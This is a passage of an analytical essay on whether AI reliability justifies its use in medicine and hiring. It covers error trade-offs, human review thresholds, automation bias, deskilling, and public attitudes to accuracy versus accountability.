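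Sometimes the alternative to AI is late help or none. Screening programmes are short of radiologists, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* predicts that their workload will grow as guidelines extend screening to more age groups. Suppose a clinic with no radiologist uses an AI that, as in the earlier example of a rare disease, finds 90 of 100 sick patients and raises 990 false alarms. Using it is worthwhile if the benefit of finding one case is more than 11 times the harm of one false alarm. That is probably true where a cheap second test is available. It may not be true where patients would go straight to surgery, or where nobody can treat the disease.

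Even people without a doctor usually have some alternative. In the Oxford study, people using 2024 chatbots were no better at identifying a condition than people using their normal methods, such as a search engine. To be worth using, a chatbot has to do better than a search engine, not just better than no help at all.

Comparing AI with having no service at all can also make a shortage permanent. A health ministry that accepts a mediocre AI because it is better than no doctor may stop trying to hire one. To avoid this, the ministry should compare the AI with the best alternative it could realistically fund with the same money, which might be a nurse, a bus to the nearest hospital or a better AI.

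### Who gains and who loses

Even if AI reduces the total number of errors, it harms some people whom the alternative would not have harmed. Suppose the doctors and the AI make their mistakes independently, at rates of 12% and 10%. If the hospital switches to the AI, 1,080 patients a year whom the doctors would have misread get a correct reading, and 880 whom the doctors would have read correctly get a wrong one. There are 200 fewer errors overall, but the 880 patients have a grievance, and they are easier to identify than those who benefited. Similarly, federal investigators are looking into a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries, but nobody can identify any children whom a human driver would have hit and a Waymo car did not.

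The usual reply is that no patient knows in advance which group they will be in. Each faces a 10% chance of an error instead of 12%, so each has reason to accept the switch if the errors are equally severe. Some patients would still prefer a doctor, for reasons largely unrelated to accuracy. But those who care only about a correct reading have no complaint about the policy, even if they are unlucky.

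This reply fails when people can tell in advance that the switch to AI will leave them worse off. Suppose the AI errs on 8% of scans from 9,000 of the patients and on 28% of scans from the other 1,000, perhaps because its training data included few people like them. Its average error rate is still 10%, while the doctors err on 12% of scans in both groups. The switch would mean 360 fewer errors for the larger group but 160 more for the smaller group, whose members would be right to object.

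Defenders of the comparative view can answer that the hospital should apply the rule to each group. If the AI reads the first group's scans and the doctors read the second group's, the hospital makes 840 errors, fewer than with either alone. This is a good answer when the hospital knows which groups do worse and can tell who belongs to them. To find out, it must test the AI on each group separately, and the smallest groups provide the fewest cases. Waymo's 2025 paper showed significantly fewer injury crashes for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists separately, but it drew on 56.7 million miles of driving. A hospital with only an overall average does not know whether the AI beats the alternative for everyone it treats.

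## The view that human review makes unreliable AI usable

The hospital in the last example made the fewest errors when the AI read one group's scans and the doctors read the other's. Human review divides the work in a similar way, but case by case. The AI reads every scan, and a person takes over when its reading looks doubtful. Supporters of this view think we should measure the reliability of the AI and its reviewers together, rather than the AI alone, because a wrong reading harms a patient only if someone acts on it. Hospitals already treat trainees this way, letting them start work before they are nearly perfect and having a senior colleague check their reports.

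Human review can fail if the AI gives no useful sign of which readings are wrong, or if reviewers accept a wrong reading.

### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

In the simplest form of selective review, the AI gives each reading a confidence score, and the hospital sets a threshold. Readings that score above the threshold take effect at once, and a radiologist makes the final decision on the rest. Raising the threshold gives radiologists more work and, if they are good at reviewing the readings, reduces errors.

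Suppose a hospital's AI misreads 1,000 of 10,000 scans, and reviewers, who catch every error in the scans they check, have to bring that down to 100. If the AI's least confident readings are exactly the wrong ones, they need to review only 900 scans, or 9%. If its confidence is unrelated to its errors, one reading in ten is wrong in any batch, so they have to review 9,000 scans to find 900 errors, and the AI saves only a tenth of the work.

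| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Review needed if confidence singles out the errors | Review needed if confidence carries no information |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9% | 90% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 95% |
| 90% | 10% | 100% |
| 80% | Target out of reach | Target out of reach |

If reviewers catch only 80% of errors, 200 wrong readings remain even when they check every scan, which is twice what the target allows. More informative confidence estimates from the AI reduce the number of scans that need review, but they don't help reviewers catch more of the errors they see. To meet the target, the hospital needs better reviewers or a more accurate AI.

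The table also assumes that reviewers never change a correct reading to a wrong one. The AI reads 9,000 scans correctly. If radiologists reviewed all of those and wrongly changed 1%, they would add 90 errors, which is almost the whole allowance.

### A test on clinical audits

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turns this arithmetic into a test that an organisation can run before deploying an AI agent. The researchers tried it on clinical audits, in which an agent searches a patient's record to answer a question about past care. One question was whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent could answer yes, no, that data were missing, or that the case was medically ambiguous, and it had to state its confidence. The researchers ran 16 systems on 750 cases.

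For any threshold, the reliability of the whole arrangement is:

reliability = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × reviewers' success rate)

The average cost of a case is the cost of running the agent plus the cost of a review multiplied by the share of cases reviewed. READY searches for the threshold with the lowest average cost that still meets a chosen reliability target. If every review costs the same, this threshold sends the fewest cases to a person.

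A threshold that works on one set of cases can fail on another, so Chatrath and colleagues chose each threshold on half of the cases, aiming five percentage points above the target, and then tested it unchanged on the other half. A system with human review passed only if the lower end of the 95% confidence range for its reliability met the target. The model GLM-5.2 failed. With people reviewing 10.9% of its cases, its estimated reliability was 76.2%, just above the target of 76%, but the lower end of the range was 72.5%. The other 15 systems passed, though one did so only by sending every case to a person.

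In the main result, two systems were about equally accurate on their own. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of audits and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To meet the 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to whether its answers were right. Given one right and one wrong answer at random, it was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% for a coin toss. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed that GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review.

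A target of 76% is far below what most people would accept in medicine, since it permits almost one wrong audit in four. The target applied to the lower end of the range, so the best estimates were somewhat higher, at 82.8% for GPT-5.4 and 85.6% for Sonnet 5. That still leaves about 17% and 14% of audits wrong. For comparison, *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an estimate that about 5% of US outpatients receive a wrong, late or missed diagnosis, though diagnosing a patient and auditing a record are different tasks. Most of the remaining errors were in answers that nobody would have checked. Based on the published figures, about 22% of these unreviewed answers were wrong for GPT-5.4 and 16% for Sonnet 5.

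Stricter accuracy targets soon remove the benefit. At a target of 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of cases. The hospital's 99% target would be impossible to meet, because Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers get 90% of cases right, and the accepted answers were less accurate than that.

The 90% figure is the weakest part of the study because it was assumed, and no person reviewed any of the cases. When Chatrath and colleagues assumed 80% instead, the share of cases needing review rose to 68.8% for GPT-5.4 and 41.6% for Sonnet 5. Across all the systems and targets they tried, the average share rose from 53% to 76%.

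Comparisons between systems at a single target are also unreliable. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to whether it was right, yet Qwen needed almost twice as much review (61.9% against 33.9%). The systems used between 5 and 36 confidence levels, so a threshold can move only in jumps, and Qwen's nearest workable threshold overshot the target. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 also shrank, to 46.9% against 41.6%, when right verdicts reached by a seriously flawed process were counted as failures.

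Chatrath and most of her colleagues work at Scale AI, which sells AI evaluation and stands to gain if customers decide that benchmark scores are not enough. They did publish the cases that fit their argument poorly along with the one that fit it well. But whether an arrangement like this is good enough for a hospital depends mostly on how many errors reviewers catch, and measuring that requires experiments with people.

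### How many errors people catch

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Even the very experienced group fell well short of the 90% of errors that the hospital needs its reviewers to catch.

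The experiment probably exaggerates the problem. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong, a much higher error rate than systems in clinical use have. No patient was at risk. But reviewers who see an error once a week may be less watchful than people who see one every few minutes.

Human review also gives little protection against cancers the AI overlooks if reviewers look mainly at what it marks. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

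In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions on their own, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could revise theirs. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

That is much better than doctors alone, but worse than the AI alone. The published counts imply that the AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians ended up right on 31 of the 92 it got wrong, but wrong on 67 of the 644 it got right. If radiologists treated all 10,000 of the hospital's scans the same way, they would raise errors from 1,000 to about 1,600. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the physicians, because the questions came from public test sets that may have been in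 the AI's training data. The result still shows why giving a human the final decision doesn't automatically make a system safer.

Cited sources made the physicians' judgement both better and worse. When physicians started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, but chance doesn't easily explain such a large difference.

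Training reviewers doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases with optional help from GPT-4o. Those who received unaltered advice scored 84.9%, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. All of the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. The trial also had no group working without AI, so the physicians given flawed advice might have done no better alone.

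Other professionals are harder to sway. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample, before and after seeing AI advice. They switched to the AI's answer in only 67 of 560 assessments, but 38 of those switches turned a right judgement into a wrong one, while 29 corrected a wrong one. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, found that participants accepted half of the AI's incorrect recommendations even though they trusted those less on average. The paper contrasts this result with an earlier study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice of any kind.

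Reviewers therefore vary too much for anyone to assume a figure such as 90%. Chatrath and colleagues themselves cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. This is less discouraging for someone who wants review because the AI is weak, since people have more to add when they are better than the AI. As models improve, reviewers who freely overrule them become more likely to do harm.

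### Whether people still say "I don't know"

A reviewer who can't tell whether an AI is right should say so and ask for another opinion or another test. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still admit they don't know when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated film called *Momo*, and always let them decline to answer. They chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, so following it was not a sensible way to save effort.

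In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the fifth experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, while in the others participants had to ask for it.

| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 36% | 6% |
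| 2 | No | 44% | 3% |
| 3 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 3 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 4 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 4 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 5 | No | 35% | 1% |
| 5 | Yes | 39% | 7% |

When people were not paid for accuracy, those without AI were right 27.5% of the time and those with it 9.2% of the time. The AI must therefore have replaced some answers that people would have got right, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge. In the experiment that measured confidence, unpaid people were also much surer of themselves with AI, averaging 76 out of 100 compared with 30 without it.

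Payment helped a little. In the third and fourth experiments, people with money at stake asked for the AI's advice less often. In all three experiments that offered payment, they were right more often when AI was available. But they still rarely declined to answer. In the fourth experiment, the average person with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for someone without it.

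The participants were online volunteers answering film trivia with 10 cents at stake, so the results may not apply to professionals such as radiologists, who have much more at stake. The AI was also wrong almost every time by design, so the experiments don't show what happens when it is usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues expect the effect to appear wherever an AI supplies a confident answer, but they did not test it on other subjects or with professionals. Their result is still a warning for any arrangement that depends on reviewers to pass on the cases they are unsure about, because they will pass on too few if seeing the AI's answer makes them feel sure.

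### Loss of skill

Review can also get worse over time, because people who rely on an AI may lose the ability to catch its errors. The best-known evidence comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that in the three months before the AI arrived, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, their rate in colonoscopies without AI was 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so the drop could reflect different patients or the time of year.

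A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. The rate for inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each procedure.

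The Norwegian trial is larger and followed the same doctors for longer, so a lasting loss as big as the Polish drop now looks unlikely. Both studies are compatible with a smaller loss. The two studies may also have measured different things. The Polish doctors were working without AI while their centres still used it routinely, whereas the Norwegian doctors no longer had it. Doctors who switch back and forth may pay less attention on the days without AI, even if their skill is intact. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so perhaps they never came to depend on it.

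Neither study followed anyone for decades or looked at people who learned the job with AI from the start. Selective review could be a particular problem for such trainees. If the AI handles the 90% of scans it is confident about, they mainly see the odd and difficult ones, and may never learn what an ordinary scan looks like.

### When review works

The strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together is the MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden, in which the AI's risk score decided whether one radiologist or two read each scan. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual two radiologists, and was equally good at clearing healthy women. A hospital could copy this arrangement, but it would save less than accepting the AI's confident readings without review, because a radiologist still looked at every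 scan.

The same review suggests that such systems succeed because their output takes little effort to check. The AI marks a spot, and the radiologist looks at it. When a chatbot offers a diagnosis, checking it takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. In a trial with 50 physicians, access to GPT-4 barely changed their scores on difficult written cases (76% with it, 74% without), although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The review's explanation is plausible, though nobody has tested it directly. A separate review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, supports it with evidence that people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to verify.

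Easy checks help only if people do them and the results are informative. Every invented citation in Charlotin's database of court cases got past someone who could have looked it up. The sources in the skin study were easy to read, but sometimes seemed to support a wrong answer. Explanations can also fail to protect reviewers from bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and showing them a visual explanation of the advice did not prevent this.

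Many designers also want reviewers to form their own judgement before they see the AI's. Suppose a doctor who errs on 12% of scans reads each one without seeing the output of the AI, which errs on 10%. If their errors are independent, the doctor and the AI disagree on 19.6% of scans and are both wrong on 1.2%. A second doctor who settled every disagreement correctly would leave 120 errors, just over the target. But the hospital would be paying one doctor to read every scan and another to read about a fifth of them, and more errors would remain if the first doctor and the AI tended to make the same mistakes.

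Reviewers may not do better by judging a case before they see the AI's answer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 clinicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnoses with theirs and criticised both. Clinicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when they answered before seeing its analysis, and 85% when they saw the analysis first. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant overall, but clinicians did better on final diagnoses and next steps when they saw the AI's analysis first.

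One reason may be that when clinicians answered first, the AI received their answers along with the case, so its opinion was not independent. In a sample of those cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A hospital that wants two independent opinions has to keep the doctor's view from the AI as well as the AI's view from the doctor. The AI in this trial was also good, and seeing good advice early does little harm. Judging first should matter more when the AI is often wrong, but the physicians in the skin study answered first and still abandoned 17 of 48 right answers after receiving wrong advice.

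Reviewers also need enough time. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice, but it made their errors larger. This is a problem for a hospital that buys AI to save radiologists' time. If it sends them only the doubtful scans but expects them to work at the old pace, they get harder cases with no extra time for each one.

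How well human review works depends heavily on the reviewers and the task, so a hospital has to measure its own reviewers. Having someone sign each report, as rules on human oversight may require, doesn't measure how well they review. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, so that a hospital can count the right answers clinicians abandon as well as the wrong ones they correct. The hospital could also add unannounced test cases to the queue, using old scans that the AI is known to misread. Reviewers who caught 29 of these in a row would show, with 95% confidence, that they catch at least 90% of errors of that kind. If they miss several, the hospital can give them more time, change what the AI shows them, or stop using it for those scans.

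## The view that accuracy is not the main objection

According to the fourth view, much of the scepticism about AI concerns who makes a decision and who answers for it when it is wrong, so better accuracy alone would not remove that scepticism. A hospital could show that its AI and its reviewers together make very few errors, and some patients could still object. Gallup's polling fits this view, since Americans came to think better of AI's performance at particular jobs while their overall opinion of AI worsened.

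Quinnipiac University came close to testing this view in a March 2026 poll. It asked adults whose reading of medical scans they would rather rely on if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. Only 3% chose AI alone, 14% a human alone, and 81% a combination. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, took the result as a sign of the distrust of AI found throughout the poll.

The 81% may not distrust AI at all. Using two readers is a sound way to get a more accurate answer if they make different mistakes, and respondents weren't told that AI alone would be more accurate than AI and a human together. Pairing AI with a human worked well in the MASAI breast-screening trial and less well in the study of skin conditions, but few of the people polled would have known that.

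Accuracy is a weaker explanation for the 14% who chose a human alone, because they turned down the more accurate reader even as a second opinion. Some may not have believed that the AI was more accurate. The share choosing a human alone was 20% in households earning under $50,000 a year and 8% to 10% in richer ones. That gap could reflect different experiences of hospitals as much as different views of AI.

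### Who decides, and whether people are told

Opposition is much stronger when AI would decide who gets something. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports on the National AI Opinion Monitor, which surveyed 5,154 US adults online in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, unsupervised, on who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% wanted no AI involvement. Some would let AI assist without making the final decision, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole. The sample was not random, though the researchers weighted it to match the population.

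Unlike the Quinnipiac question, these questions didn't ask people to assume the AI was accurate. Someone who wants no AI in parole hearings may think it would misjudge prisoners, or that no machine should decide how long a person stays in prison.

Another result from the same project is harder to attribute to accuracy. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures were 44% and 56%. Democrats and Republicans use the same chatbots, so the models' error rates can't explain why confidence fell in one group and rose in the other. The change of president in January 2025 is a more likely cause, in which case people were partly judging whoever they thought was in charge of AI. Only 5% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI's development is led by people or organisations representing their interests,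 while 47% said it isn't and 46% didn't know enough to say.

People also want to know when AI is involved. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) found in June that 72% of 3,488 adults thought it extremely or very important for a doctor to tell them. But 46% are not sure whether AI has played any part in their care. While 63% want more say over its use, 21% are comfortable with the say they have.

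Whether people want to be told that AI is being used depends partly on how much harm an error could do. In the Pew survey, 81% wanted to know if AI analysed their scans or made a diagnosis, compared with 64% for prescription refills and 56% for booking an appointment. Disclosure is partly a protection against mistakes, because a patient who knows that AI read a scan can ask for a second reading. But more than half wanted to be told even about scheduling, where a mistake rarely does much harm and the patient would usually notice it.

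### How people react to a machine's mistakes

Psychologists were studying resistance to accurate machines long before chatbots. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies, reported in *Algorithm Aversion*, in which people chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts of real outcomes or to a person's. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done. Some first saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. They then picked either the model or themselves to make ten more forecasts, and earned a dollar for each one that was close enough.

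The model forecast more accurately than people in every study, but participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it. This held even in the groups that saw both sets of forecasts, where 83% of participants had watched the model beat the person. When the task was ranking US states by airline passengers, the human forecasters made nearly twice as much error as the model, and participants were still less likely to choose the model after seeing its results. Seeing a person's mistakes had no comparable effect on their willingness to choose the person.

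This is good evidence that better accuracy may not win people over, at least while some errors remain visible. But it is weak evidence that they object to a lack of accountability, because nobody in these studies had to answer for a bad forecast, whether it came from the model or a person. People abandoned the model largely because they lost confidence in its forecasts, so they were reacting to its accuracy but misjudged it. The business-school model's forecasts were also far from perfect, earning about $1.78 of a possible $10, compared with $1.38 for the human forecasters. But confidence doesn't explain everything, since most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

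Other experiments have found the reverse. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, report six experiments in which ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included estimating something from a picture and forecasting the popularity of songs. The effect weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly also relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and Logg and colleagues found that this made them less accurate.

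The two sets of results are fairly consistent. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were also more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts instead of their own, and those who hadn't seen the model perform had more confidence in it than in the human. So people dislike giving up their own judgement and are harsh on a machine once they have seen it fail, but they don't seem to start out against algorithms in general. The same team's follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly, which suggests that they want some control over the result.

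Recent studies of conversational AI show that labelling advice as human or AI affects how people judge it, though they don't repeat Dietvorst and colleagues' design. Digital Health Insights describes an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which people compared doctors' answers to medical questions with a language model's, without knowing which were which. They preferred the model's answers, even when those were wrong. When people do know the source, they tend to favour the human. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI*, participants trusted a human nurse more than an AI one, though whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered more.

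### Resistance to medical AI

In medicine, some apparent objections to machines are doubts about accuracy. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence* that people were less willing to use care from an AI than the same care from a human. They attributed this to the worry that an AI will overlook what is particular about a patient, which they call uniqueness neglect. The resistance disappeared when the AI's care was described as personalised, when the patient was someone else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision.

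A patient can accept that an AI is right 90% of the time and still doubt that it will be right about them. This doubt is about reliability, and it is sometimes justified, because a system that is accurate on average can still do badly for some groups. Better evidence about how the AI performs on similar patients should therefore reduce this resistance.

The same experiments set off a dispute over how much accuracy matters. In three of them, people rated their preference between two providers on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant indifference and higher scores favoured the second provider. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, pointed out that the average score was above 4 whenever the second provider was an AI with a better record than the human. For skin cancer screening, it was 4.64 when the AI was slightly better and 5.97 when it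 was much better. Accuracy had two to three times as large an effect as whether the second provider was human.

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* that they had never said people always refuse AI. They had found that people count the use of AI as a drawback, which a large enough advantage in accuracy can outweigh. In a further experiment with three-way choices, the type of provider mattered most, accuracy came a close second and price was a distant third. But accuracy ranged only from 81% to 87%, and it would probably have come first with a wider range.

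A larger study of patients supports Pezzo and Beckstead's emphasis. MacKenzie reports in *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* that people choosing between mock medical visits were much more likely to pick one where the AI performed at least as well as a specialist. A clinician's presence raised the likelihood of choosing a visit by 18.4%, and oversight of the AI also mattered, but performance mattered more than human involvement.

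### Someone to hold to account

Some philosophers think that people can't trust a machine at all, however accurate it is. In her 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*, Annette Baier distinguished trusting someone from merely relying on them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk. If he overslept, he would disappoint them but not betray them, because he wasn't taking the walk for their sake. On this view, a patient can rely on an AI's reading of a scan but can trust only the people behind it, such as the doctor or staff at the hospital or company, because people can promise to take care, explain themselves, apologise and lose their jobs.

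If that is right, patients have no basis for trusting a 99% accurate AI when nobody is answerable for its errors. This doesn't mean a human must make each decision. An airline answers for its planes even when the autopilot is flying, and a hospital could do the same for an AI that reads scans alone. The argument does rule out an arrangement in which the doctor blames the software, the company blames the hospital's settings and the patient gets no explanation from anyone.

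In *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this the problem of "many hands and eyes" and think AI makes it worse in government. In their experiment, citizens considered people more legitimate than AI systems as the ones holding decisions to account. Having a second AI audit the first is therefore unlikely to satisfy many people, even if the audit is good.

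The British philosopher Onora O'Neill is more sceptical about trust as a goal. In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, she argued that societies should aim for trust in people and institutions that deserve it, since trusting the untrustworthy is a mistake. To place trust well, people need evidence that someone is competent, honest and reliable. An AI's accuracy is evidence only of competence. A patient also needs to know whether the hospital would admit a wrong reading by the AI. O'Neill was also wary of heavy systems of targets and audits, because professionals may end up serving the auditors instead of their patients.

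### Separating errors from accountability

A simpler explanation for the demand for accountability is that people expect AI to make mistakes. People don't ask who is accountable for a pocket calculator's arithmetic, because they expect it to be correct. If people want a right of appeal only because they think AI will often be wrong, then accuracy is their main objection, and the demand should fade as AI improves.

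Opinion polls can't settle this, because the people who expect errors are often the same ones who want accountability. An experiment can settle it by varying error rates and accountability separately. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather be judged by. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. Independently of the error rate, the researchers randomly varied who made the decision and what a rejected applicant could do about it.

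| Change to the hiring system | Increase in how often people chose it |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| A human decides after AI suggestions or screening, instead of AI alone | 27.2 points |
| Applicants can have a human re-review a rejection | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
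| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 points |

Putting a human in charge increased a system's popularity about as much as removing two-thirds of the errors. The experiment didn't test error rates below 10%, but if the trend continued there, an AI that decided alone and never wrongly rejected anyone would be only about as popular as a system in which a human decided and 19% of qualified applicants were wrongly rejected.

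The right of appeal gives the clearest test of the simpler explanation, that people value an appeal only for the errors it corrects. Offering an appeal made people 15.6 points more likely to choose a system, while each percentage-point cut in wrongful rejections made them about 1.4 points more likely to choose it. If the simpler explanation were right, an appeal would therefore be equivalent to about 11 percentage points fewer wrongful rejections. At the middle error rate of 20%, people would have to expect appeals to reverse roughly 55% of wrongful rejections. With the same expectation, an appeal would add about 8 points at a 10% error rate and 23 points at a 30% error rate. Its effect hardly changed with the error rate, and the statistical test ruled out a shift of more than 3 points either way.

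Human involvement didn't become more valuable as errors rose, with an advantage of 28.5 points at the lowest error rate and 23.9 at the highest. People only slightly preferred a human who saw every application to one who saw only those the AI had let through, although the second can't help anyone the AI wrongly rejects.

These results count against the idea that people want recourse only to fix errors, but they don't show why people do want it. Wang and colleagues suggest that applicants may value being treated with respect through a fair procedure. They also acknowledge that applicants may have doubted that appeals would work in a system that made many errors, or may have taken the offer of an appeal as a hint that the system performed better than its stated error rate. Either belief could have kept a wish for error correction from showing in their choices. The choices were hypothetical,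 the sample came from an online panel, and appealing took no time or effort. Even the best system wrongly rejected one qualified applicant in ten, so the experiment can't show whether people would still want an appeal against an AI that was almost never wrong.

### What people give up for accuracy

When people must choose between accuracy and accountability, they often choose accuracy. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement* reports a study in which more than 3,000 Germans chose between algorithms that predict burglaries or skin cancer. The algorithms differed in how many cases they caught, who could inspect how they worked, whether those affected had a say in the design, and what they cost. The paper concludes that people readily give up transparency and involvement for small gains in effectiveness.

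Whether the gains were small depends on the starting point. When the algorithms caught 5% to 15% of cases, people valued transparency as much as catching about four more cases in every hundred, which would nearly double the performance of the weakest algorithm. When the algorithms caught 85% to 95%, people valued transparency more, as we would expect if the fourth view were right. They valued it as much as catching more than six extra cases in every hundred, which would cut missed cases by at least 40% for a system that misses 15.

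Attitudes to explanations show a similar pattern. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. Participants wanted AI decisions to be explainable when the system was 60% accurate, and only slightly less so when it was 90% accurate. When they had to trade explainability against accuracy, they leaned towards accuracy, and more strongly when the stakes were high. The trade-off was lopsided, though, because one end of the scale was a fully explainable AI that was "not at all accurate", which would be useless.

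How much people care about accuracy probably also depends on the field. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two UK citizens' juries, each of 18 people who deliberated for five days. The jurors favoured accuracy over explanations in health care, but in other fields they valued explanations at least as much. A patient and a doctor both want the right diagnosis, and a later test may show whether they got it. In hiring, the employer and a rejected applicant have different interests, and often no later test will show who deserved the job. A low error rate is therefore less reassuring to the applicant than to the patient, and the applicant may also dispute what counts as an error.

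In medicine, accuracy seems to be the main consideration for most people, but it doesn't replace accountability. In hiring, the two carry roughly equal weight.

Institutions can also easily satisfy the demand for accountability with measures that do no good. In the German study, people valued letting the police see roughly how an algorithm worked about as highly as thorough testing by independent experts. Putting a human in charge can be just as ineffective, since a hospital could win patients over by having a doctor sign off on every AI reading without looking at it. By O'Neill's standard, that would be worse than doing nothing, because it would increase trust without making the hospital more trustworthy.

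The hospital would do better to tell patients that an AI reads their scans, name a doctor who is responsible for the results, and let any patient ask for a radiologist's reading. If 5% of its 10,000 patients asked, the radiologists would have 500 extra scans to read. If those patients were no more likely than others to have a wrong reading, and the radiologists caught 90% of errors, the hospital would correct only 45 of its 1,000 errors and would still need another way to deal with the other 955.

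## Whether more capable models become more reliable

The hospital could also wait for a better model, but this would ease its doubts only if AI becomes more dependable as it becomes more capable. In that case, scepticism based on this year's models will soon be out of date. The evidence so far suggests that a new model usually does a given task more dependably than its predecessor. But models remain erratic on tasks near the limit of their abilities, and people keep giving them harder tasks that reach that limit.

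### Four kinds of reliability

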